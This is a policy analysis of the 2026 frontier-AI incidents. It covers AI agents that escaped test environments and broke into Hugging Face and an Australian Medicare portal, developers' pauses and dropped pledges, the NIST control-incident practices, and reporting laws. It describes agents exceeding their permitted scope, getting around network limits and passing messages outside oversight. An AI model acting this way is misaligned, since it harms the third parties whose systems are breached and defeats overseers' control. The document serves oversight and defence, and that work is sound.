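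Anthropic's largest commitment of staff was a company-wide effort that began in April, before the July incidents, so it was not a response to them. About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy, some researchers joined them, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. One result is that fewer people and automated accounts now have standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

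Setting criteria in advance is a mature way to run such a project. But Anthropic admits that the effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", where the problems then occurred. Borrowed engineers also return to their old jobs, so the improvements will last only if permanent staff maintain them, and only Anthropic can currently tell whether they do. For comparison, Microsoft announced in September 2024 that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its own security programme, which suggests how much work can build up when a system is neglected.

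Both companies also paused some of their work. Nolan (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and that Anthropic had become the second leading developer to disclose a pause, which lasted several weeks. Anthropic suspended training only in the riskier environments for unreleased models. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still suspended, pending a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones.

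These pauses delayed work and gave engineers time to install controls before it restarted. Keeping some environments shut until someone has reviewed them is particularly encouraging, because the restart then depends on completing a specific task. By contrast, after OpenAI's two-day stop in early July, testing resumed before anyone had worked out what the agents were doing.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

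Anthropic had fewer formal obligations to pause in the summer of 2026 than it would have had a year earlier. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it originally committed to pause if its safeguards fell short of what its models required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It instead publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, and it disclosed the missing filters in one of those reports.

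There is a serious argument for the change. If one developer stops while less careful rivals continue, the rivals may reach dangerous capabilities first, and the company that stopped will have less influence over what follows. Anthropic says it wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. But Anthropic itself judges how far ahead it is, and the argument would be stronger if outsiders could check this. A commitment with this kind of condition also lapses when competition is fiercest, which is when a company is most likely to cut corners.

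The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and it advised Anthropic to reverse its change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

The August pauses show that a company may stop even without a firm pledge to do so. But they came after models had broken into other organisations' systems, and each company decided for itself what to suspend and when it was safe to resume. Employees could have cited an earlier pledge in June, when stopping could still have prevented the harm.

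## Writing operational practice into a standard

Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause because it had written the pledge itself. A government rule would bind the company, but someone has to decide what the rule requires, and an inspector cannot check compliance with an instruction to be more careful. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, classifies rules by whether the regulator steps in when a company plans its work, when it acts, or when the results appear.

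### Three kinds of rule

A prescriptive rule specifies what a company must do, such as making staff change their passwords every 90 days. Such rules are easy to follow and check, and they let companies with little expertise rely on other people's expertise. They fail when the rule-writer chose the wrong measure or the measure has become outdated. Staff who had to change their passwords often added a number to the old one, and in 2017 NIST advised against routine changes. The payment card industry's standard still required them for several more years.

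A performance-based rule sets a result and lets the company choose the cheapest or best way to achieve it. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has this form, since it lists outcomes but "does not prescribe how outcomes should be achieved". Measuring the result honestly is difficult. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Rare disasters are even harder to measure. If a law had forbidden developers to let models break into other companies, Anthropic would have believed until late July 2026 that it was complying, although its models had been breaking into other companies since at least April.

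A management-based rule requires a company to keep a system for managing its risks and to show that the system works. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator must now write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that its installation is safe enough. This approach suits industries where sites differ and companies know more than their regulator.

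Safety cases typically fail by becoming paperwork that nobody believes or uses. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and had missed the most serious dangers.

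Coglianese and Lazer thought that management-based rules work best where companies vary widely and regulators cannot easily measure results. Frontier developers fit that description only in part. A regulator would struggle to measure how well a company judges an unusual alert. But it can easily measure whether a test machine can reach the internet, and the result means the same thing at every company. It therefore makes sense to use fixed tests for system settings and management-based rules for decisions.

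### What the EU Code and SB 53 require

The security part of the EU Code of Practice is mainly management-based. Each signatory sets a security goal by specifying which attackers it intends to keep out, taking into account its models' current and likely future capabilities. It must then adopt measures that meet the goal. An appendix lists specific measures, such as sandboxes around models, but a signatory may substitute others that achieve the same objective.

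Kodama and Chen note that signatories may apply stricter security to models further along in development. That is reasonable for preventing theft, because a half-trained model is worth less to a thief, but it is riskier for containment. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype, and one of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

California's SB 53 requires every large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The law lists the topics, and the company writes the content and can be fined for not following it. On cybersecurity, the framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The leaks of March 2026 did not involve weights, so a company could keep every promise on that topic and still leave a store of drafts open. Other required topics, including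 the response to critical safety incidents and the risks of using models internally, are more relevant to what went wrong in OpenAI's tests.

A company that writes its own binding rules has a reason to write them loosely. California can fine a developer that promises to test the network boundary before every run and then skips a test, but if the developer promises only "appropriate isolation", a violation is much harder to prove. The developer can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Frameworks also tend to contain little operational detail. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which CIO Dive describes as a response to the Californian law, has about two pages on security risk management.

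SB 53 does offer a way to make these promises more precise. A framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a good standard exists and a developer writes it into its framework, California can enforce it without passing another law.

### The ten Key Practices

The closest thing to such a standard is a set of ten voluntary "Key Practices" for incidents during training and evaluation, which NIST published on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The document uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI because a recent executive order told agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's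 *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The table follows the order in the National Law Review, with some details from The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Stage | Practice | What the agencies ask operators to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls | Give agents only the access a task needs; use disposable machines where possible; permit only listed network destinations, through a monitored gateway; be able to cut an agent off quickly |
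| Prepare | 2. Get people and the organisation ready | Hold drills; score the severity of incidents; bring in outside auditors; assess risks before a run, and start only if senior leaders are satisfied |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Define each agent's boundary; watch the model, the software around it, the machine and the network; plant decoys that reveal an escape |
| Detect | 4. Check and protect the monitors | Keep agents away from logs and monitoring tools; attack the monitors to find their weaknesses |
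| Respond | 5. Collect and analyse evidence | Preserve weights, environments and time-stamped logs; have people verify key facts; look for the same failure in similar agents |
| Respond | 6. Shut down unwanted activity | Stop affected runs automatically; pause similar agents; revoke credentials; rebuild compromised environments |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before resuming | Confirm that monitors, network limits and shutdown tools work; check that the new controls would have caught the incident; record the remaining risk |
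| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including those it only passed through; share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Notify the government | Meet legal reporting duties; volunteer further details of incidents and near misses |
| Report | 10. Inform the public | Share details as early as feasible, where appropriate |

Practice 1 undermines much of OpenAI's defence that its models had used unknown software flaws. The agencies advise operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A company that follows this advice has to plan for what happens after a barrier fails, even if it does not know which one will.

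The agencies' Practice 7 is the most relevant to the restart of 7 July. OpenAI had checked that the repaired package store blocked outside access. Under the practice, it would also have tested the monitors and shutdown tools, shown by a replay or some other means that the new controls would have caught what the agents had done, and documented its decision to resume. The controls might have passed a replay, because the agents later found a new route. But to prepare one, someone would have had to read the record of the first escape, which probably included the agents' messages.

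The second practice lets one risk assessment cover many runs, which saves work but also repeats any mistaken assumption across them. Senior leaders' satisfaction with an assessment is evidence only if somebody has checked what they were told. For example, Anthropic's mistaken belief that Irregular's machines were offline could have gone into a single assessment, satisfied senior leaders, and applied to thousands of tests.

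In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the four monitored layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts and keys through which an agent acts. His company sells security services, but his objection has some merit. OpenAI's agents used credentials extensively, and the receiving system's login records provide evidence an agent cannot easily alter. The advice to limit access and revoke credentials covers part of this gap.

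Most of the practices are management-based, but a few are prescriptive, such as the list of permitted destinations. A company could adopt all ten and still have to decide how often to test a boundary and who may stop a run at night. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review nevertheless expect the practices to become a benchmark for reasonable care.

### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 certify

Companies already pay outsiders to vouch for their security, and business customers often ask for the results before signing a contract. ISO 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the policies, risk assessments and reviews a company uses to decide what to protect and how. A certification body examines the system, reviews it more briefly each year, and renews the certificate after three years if the company still qualifies. An annex to the standard lists 93 controls,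 including one on managing configurations. The company decides which apply and must justify any it leaves out.

SOC 2 is an accountancy firm's report on a company's controls and is not, strictly speaking, a certification. The firm uses criteria set by the American professional body for accountants. Every report covers security, and a company can add other subjects such as privacy. In a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the controls were well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, they also judge whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

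Anthropic was advertising an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report before it leaked its drafts and its source code. The auditors may not have made a mistake. A certificate covers the part of the company named on it, which may not include the tool that publishes the blog. The auditors also test the controls the company has described. If the control is "an employee checks each release", they look for the employee's sign-off, which the leaked release would also have.

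Auditors also work from samples. If a company makes 250 releases in a year and one contains internal files, an auditor who examines 25 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. Sampling can catch a control that fails often, but it is likely to miss a rare slip with serious consequences.

The results also go out of date. FedScoop's commentary on government networks, *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, argues that a completed assessment cannot establish whether today's defences and response procedures will work together. Certification still has some value, since a company with no list of its systems and no incident procedure would struggle to pass. But it gives customers evidence of the company's habits over the past year, which may not reflect its current settings because those can change in an afternoon.

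### Three failures turned into clauses

A more useful standard would attach a test to each requirement, so that an inspector can see a result as well as a policy. The example clauses below are based on the open store of drafts at Anthropic, the unsealed tests that Irregular built, and OpenAI's alert of 27 June.

| | Open store | Untested boundary | Alert without escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Every system that holds unpublished material refuses strangers by default. Any public setting needs written approval. | The developer records before each run whether the test may use the internet. If it may not, the run starts only after attempts to connect have failed. | When an agent acts outside its permitted scope, staff stop the run within 30 minutes unless the duty officer signs a reason to continue. A stopped run restarts only after the officer signs an account of what the agent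 was doing. |
| Test | Each day a program outside the company, with no password, lists every file it can open. Staff compare the list with what the company meant to publish. | A script on the machine that the model will use tries several routes out, before the run and every hour during it. | An unannounced drill every three months plants a false alert outside office hours. |
| Evidence | Dated lists and approvals | The script's log, filed with the test results | The alert, the decision, the reasons and the times |
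| Named owner | The manager of that system | An employee of the developer, even if a supplier runs the test | A duty officer who has no responsibility for release dates |

The open-store clause would very probably have prevented the leak of the Mythos draft, or cut the exposure from almost two weeks to a day. The comparison with what the company meant to publish is important because, if the outside reconstruction of the leak is right, somebody had marked the draft as published, and a simpler test that tried to open one private file would have passed. The first daily list would have been inconveniently long, with close to 3,000 entries. The easiest way to shorten it would have been to require a password for everything, as Anthropic eventually did.

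This clause fails if the system isn't on the list to scan, and a security team can easily overlook a publishing tool that another department bought. The NSA's recent advice on basic security, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026), treats a network inventory as a foundation and lists default configurations among the common weaknesses. For tools that run on a supplier's computers, the company's invoices may give a better inventory than a scan of its network.

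The untested-boundary clause would have stopped the runs behind the Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google incidents if the connections were already open when the runs began. If the script took ten seconds, checking each of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review once would have used about 390 hours of machine time and almost no staff time. The script needs to try several routes, because a machine that cannot load a web page may still reach the internet another way. Requiring the owner to be an employee of the developer also settles the question that Anthropic and Irregular left open, although a contract would still have to give that employee access to the supplier's machines. Participants in a NIST workshop in May saw a general need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

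A connection test would not have stopped the run that reached Hugging Face, so preventing that incident depends on the escalation clause, which is the least certain of the three. A duty officer might have agreed with the on-call staff on 27 June, signed a statement that hacking is normal in a hacking test, and let the run continue. Under the clause, though, the run would stop if nobody made a decision. The clause also creates a record, which a colleague could have found on 5 July.

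The restart rule would probably have done more, because the officer would have had to find out about the agents' messages before signing. On 19 July, the 30-minute limit would have shortened a delay of more than five hours. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May had no automatic alert to act on, so the clause should also cover anything an employee notices.

This is already familiar to people who handle security incidents. The Key Practices build on NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells, in a summary of that guidance, says an incident policy usually specifies which roles may "confiscate, disconnect, or shut down technology assets". Saul (2026), who runs the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers with incidents, advises companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking their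 service, and the consequences of doing nothing. An officer who has those answers in writing can decide within 30 minutes.

The drill matters because this clause is the easiest to satisfy with paperwork alone. An inspector could also count how often an officer stopped a run and how often they signed a reason to continue. If an officer has signed 200 reasons to continue and never stopped a run, either the alerts are poor or the officer is signing out of habit.

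### Rules that age

AI changes faster than most regulators can write rules. NIST took nearly 13 years to update its 2012 general guidance on incident response, and it already plans to revise the 2025 edition for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that failures involving agents may unfold faster than people can react. If that happens, a 30-minute limit will be as outdated as a rule requiring new passwords every 90 days.

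The objection is stronger against technical details than against basic duties. A requirement to keep strangers out of private files would have made sense thirty years ago, and most of the lapses of 2026 were of that familiar kind. Legislators can put the lasting duty in the law and leave details, such as time limits and the routes a script must try, to an annex that an agency revises every year. An expiry date on the annex would force the agency to review it. California's law has a weak version of this, in which a state department recommends annual updates to the definitions of who is covered.

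An agency may lack the staff and money to revise the standard. A developer should therefore be able to use a different method if it can show that the method passes the same test, as signatories to the EU Code can.

### Checklists and judgement

People who fill in forms may stop thinking about the danger, as the Nimrod case suggests. Surgery offers better evidence, though it is mixed. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, deaths after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when surgical teams adopted a short checklist. The Canadian province of Ontario then in effect required its hospitals to use one. A 2014 study of 101 of them found a much smaller fall in deaths, from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance, although the hospitals reported very high compliance. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had volunteered and trained their staff, whereas some in Ontario may have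 filled in the checklist without properly doing the checks.

A standard can reduce the risk of box-ticking by requiring evidence that a check was carried out. An employee can tick "network isolated" without looking, but a log of failed connections has to come from a machine that tried to connect. The escalation clause relies on judgement throughout, and requires only that a particular person exercise it and write down the reasons. Keeping records still takes time away from looking for dangers that nobody has listed, which is a good reason to keep the number of clauses small and to automate the tests.

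### Who can afford to comply

Detailed standards cost roughly the same to read, implement and document regardless of a company's size. A hypothetical standard that costs $2 million a year would take 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $20 billion. NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* reports a complaint from critics close to the White House that the big developers want this advantage and are lobbying for rules that protect their dominance.

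The usual reply is to scale duties with risk. The American state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This protects small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of risk, because a small company that tests a model with its safeguards removed can do as much harm as a large one. Irregular trains no frontier models, so those laws do not apply to it directly, yet its settings affected four of the largest developers.

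Risk would be a better measure than revenue, but a developer often runs a test because it does not yet know how dangerous a model is. A standard could avoid that problem by using facts known in advance, such as whether the safeguards are off, whether the task involves hacking, and whether the model can run its own code. An ordinary chatbot test might then need no special precautions, while a hacking test with the safeguards off would need the boundary script, live monitoring and a duty officer. A small company would pay for the strictest duties only if it chose to do the most dangerous work.

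### What OpenAI asked governments to require

On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which argues that the Hugging Face break-in shows the need for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. OpenAI wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: frontier developers, companies that host and run models, companies that offer AI products, and users. A testing firm such as Irregular would presumably fall into one of these groups, but it is not obvious which. OpenAI also wants lessons from incidents involving agents to strengthen alignment, monitoring, security and incident response, and promises separate proposals on the pace of development.

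This goes further than the company's requests in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law based on the California, New York and Illinois statutes. The law would have required security for unreleased model weights and incident reports for deployed models, but neither requirement would clearly have covered a research prototype that escaped from a test. The proposal also called for annual independent audits and federal rules that would override state laws on the same risks. In September, according to NDTV, OpenAI said voluntary commitments were inadequate and endorsed four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against. It also asked that any national framework apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models.

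OpenAI's request is not wrong just because the company has an interest in the outcome. A national rule may be easier to comply with than several state ones, and a company that has just suffered a breach benefits when the whole industry has to improve. The duty to secure "the systems they control" would cover all the lapses at Anthropic and OpenAI described above, but it is so broad that, without added tests for compliance, a company could claim to have met it at almost any time before an incident.

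The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of the June blueprint, which it said reads as a list of obligations but is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". An auditor cannot check a company against a common standard until someone has written one. OpenAI has said it will work with other developers on industry standards "with or without government support". The developers could start with the boundary script, which each could run before its next test without any new law.

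## Incident reporting: what must be reported, to whom and when

Developers can learn from another developer's unsealed test only if somebody tells them about it. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records, and its findings exposed the same fault in tests of OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models. California officials said that state law had not required OpenAI to report the incident. A reporting law has to specify which events companies must report, how soon, and to whom.

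### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) states that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It counts both events that caused real-world harm and near misses as incidents. The American agencies' Key Practices of October 2026 offer more specific definitions, which the National Law Review presents alongside the older legal definition of a cybersecurity incident.

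American federal law roughly defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaks or threatens to break security rules. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the incident rather than its target. One or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task or the measures that keep people in charge. A control near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An agent that breaks into another company causes both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

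| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leaves a store of drafts open, with no attacker | Probably, because it exposed confidential files | No, because no agent was involved |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment and fails | Probably, if the attempt broke security rules | Arguable; otherwise a near miss if it could foreseeably have succeeded |
| OpenAI's agents take over its package store in June, harming no outsider | Yes | Yes |

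The failed attempt may count as an incident because the agencies' definition covers actions that compromise a policy as well as those that compromise a control. An agent that tries to get online against the rules has broken a policy even if the network blocks it.

The word "uninstructed" is also hard to apply. The agencies exclude actions that the operator or an attacker directed, so it is not a control incident when an agent obeys commands that a stranger has hidden in a web page. When a model in Irregular's test attacked a real company instead of its fictional namesake, the developer could have argued that the model was following instructions. The better reading is probably that the attack was uninstructed, because nobody had told the model to attack a real company.

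### Three sets of deadlines

The legal duties to report come from state and European law, not from the agencies' definitions. The table's triggers and time limits for California and the EU follow Kodama and Chen, who describe New York's law as quite similar to California's apart from its shorter deadline and more detailed safety frameworks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
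|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls | Similar to California | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
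| Time allowed | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| When the clock starts | Discovery of the incident | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the governor's office | When the company becomes aware that its model was involved |
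| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 | Annual report from the new office | The Code requires no publication of individual reports |

The EU and California rules differ more in what triggers a report than in when it is due. If someone stole a copy of a developer's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have five days to tell the European AI Office but no duty under this part of SB 53 to tell California.

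After the first notice, the Code requires the company to send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. These later reports are useful because a company rarely understands an incident in the first few days. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, a federal bill called FRONTIER would add national reporting duties and override some state law.

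### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold

In September 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief uses the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate the gaps in these laws. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for compulsory reporting.

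The wording of SB 53 suggests why. Nobody died or was injured, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The trigger for deception comes closest to applying, since OpenAI's agents had got around the company's limits. But it requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to elicit such deception. Using a message board that nobody was reading is not obviously deception, although a prosecutor might argue that it is.

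OpenAI notified EU authorities, but GovAI's summary doesn't give the date or contents of the notice. If OpenAI treated the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, it had five days to report it after learning that its model was involved, or until about 25 July. The AI Office should also eventually receive a root-cause analysis that might explain why the run continued on 27 June, though OpenAI would write the analysis itself.

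### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI took almost twelve weeks to tell the government. The fullest account, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request.

The agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and had been given the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from a government health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It got in on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had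 seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI found the break-in only after the Hugging Face incident, when it searched billions of past runs. Its security team had recorded the finding by 12 August. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the company gave formal notice. Altman may not have known about the break-in when they met.

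OpenAI's notice arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September in an inbox that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for reports of security flaws from the public. In it, OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met those requirements. He was right about the company, but the government's own handling accounted for nine days of the delay before its leaders knew.

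At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company now monitored tests live, with an alarm for unexpected use of the internet (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours (Infobae, *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to do so (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

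On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations from a Rapid Review it had ordered. It did not publish the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The third recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described this to reporters as mandatory reporting, which is a stronger commitment than considering it. Other recommendations cover possible criminal offences and protection for companies that report. The government also announced a regulator to enforce new duties, including rapid notification, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has yet to define a frontier company, a notifiable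 incident or "rapidly".

### What a deadline would have changed

By Australian dates, OpenAI recorded the break-in 54 days after it happened, and the email followed 29 days later. If 12 August counts as the date of discovery, the American deadlines would have applied as follows.

| Deadline | Latest date for notice | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August | 57 |
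| 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 69 |
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 83 |

A reporting deadline of either 72 hours or 15 days would have helped, because the flawed portal stayed online until mid-September. But the shorter deadline would have brought the report only 12 days sooner than the longer one, while prompt detection could have brought it more than seven weeks sooner.

The state laws would probably not have applied, since the break-in caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage. Reports under those laws also go to the state's own officials, so Services Australia would have learned of the break-in only if someone in California had passed the report on. The American agencies recommend telling every affected party, and a law could make this a separate duty. Governments would need to publish a contact address that someone monitors at all hours.

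A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also fails to penalize poor detection, and a developer that never searches for incidents has nothing to report. Suppose agents from two developers break into the same portal on the same day. One developer has live monitoring, finds the break-in within an hour, and reports it four days later. The other searches its records every two months, finds the break-in on day 60, and reports it on day 62. Under a 72-hour rule, only the developer with live monitoring has broken the law.

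Starting the clock at the break-in would remove that advantage, but it would give a developer that discovered an incident late a strong reason to say nothing. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, when its report would already have been months late. American health-privacy rules offer a compromise, treating a breach as discovered on the first day an organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. A regulator would then have to show what diligence required, which is easier if a standard sets out how developers should monitor their agents. The regulator could also require every report to give the dates of both the incident and its discovery. A developer with a gap of 54 days would have to explain it, and the regulator could compare that gap with other developers'.

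### Investigating incidents and sharing the lessons

GovAI recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would cover most of the serious events of 2026, but not the leaks of files and source code. GovAI also wants rules on what data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. In August, OpenAI could search for the Medicare break-in only because it still had records from June. OpenAI's responders connected the attack on Hugging Face to their own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it.

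*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that investigators would need records including activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. These can help show whether an incident came from the system itself (for example, its training data), from hostile instructions it encountered, or from a misunderstanding of the task. In the Irregular case, logs could show whether a model had confused the real company with the fictional one or had noticed the difference and carried on.

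GovAI wants independent investigations to be compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents' behaviour, but OpenAI set the scope, which left out its staff's decisions. An investigator with legal powers could have asked for the on-call log and interviewed whoever approved the restart. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also proposed an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Staffing such an agency would be difficult because many people who understand these systems work for the developers or hope to.

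GovAI's other main aim is to ensure that developers fix the failures and the rest of the industry learns about them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an existing agreement among companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but notes that its use is unclear. In July 2026 OpenAI learned about its own faulty tests from Irregular rather than through this agreement.

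*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that only developers who contribute safety information should receive it from the others, which gives companies a reason to take part. This would be a poor rule for urgent warnings, because a small developer with nothing to contribute still needs to know that its supplier's test machines are connected to the internet, and so do the owners of any systems the developer's model might attack.

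### Near misses in aviation

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to an authority from ongoing information sharing for learning and prevention. Aviation has kept the two in separate institutions for decades.

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. The next year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting scheme. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

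NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports, then publishes alerts and lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates causes and does not impose penalties. Courts cannot admit its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

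An AI scheme could copy the separation between learning and punishment more easily than the anonymity. There are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so an account of agents escaping through a package store would identify OpenAI even without naming it. A confidential scheme could still protect the engineer who reported the escape. Some lessons would not transfer between developers, because their networks differ more than airlines' procedures do, but the Irregular incidents show that developers can share a fault. Voluntary reports would not show whether incidents were becoming more frequent, since a rise could mean only that people had become more willing to report.

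### Too many reports, self-incrimination and exposed flaws

Officials could receive more near-miss reports than they can review. Anthropic's wider search flagged millions of transcripts but confirmed only four serious incidents. Reviewing even 30,000 reports, at one hour each, would occupy about 17 officials for a year.

This is a good reason not to require a report for every automatic flag. A law could instead require prompt notice when an agent gets into a system outside its permitted limits, and a periodic summary of failed attempts. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and near misses could go into the same document. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had to give prompt notice of its discovery on 27 June, because agents were moving through a network where they did not belong.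 The notice might not have stopped the run, but someone at the company would have had to describe the problem in writing two weeks before the break-in.

Companies also worry about incriminating themselves. American law can compel a company to report, since corporations have no constitutional right to silence, but a company that expects a lawsuit will have its lawyers write the report and will reveal as little as it can. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests legal protection for companies that report and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. GovAI recommends starting with a pilot.

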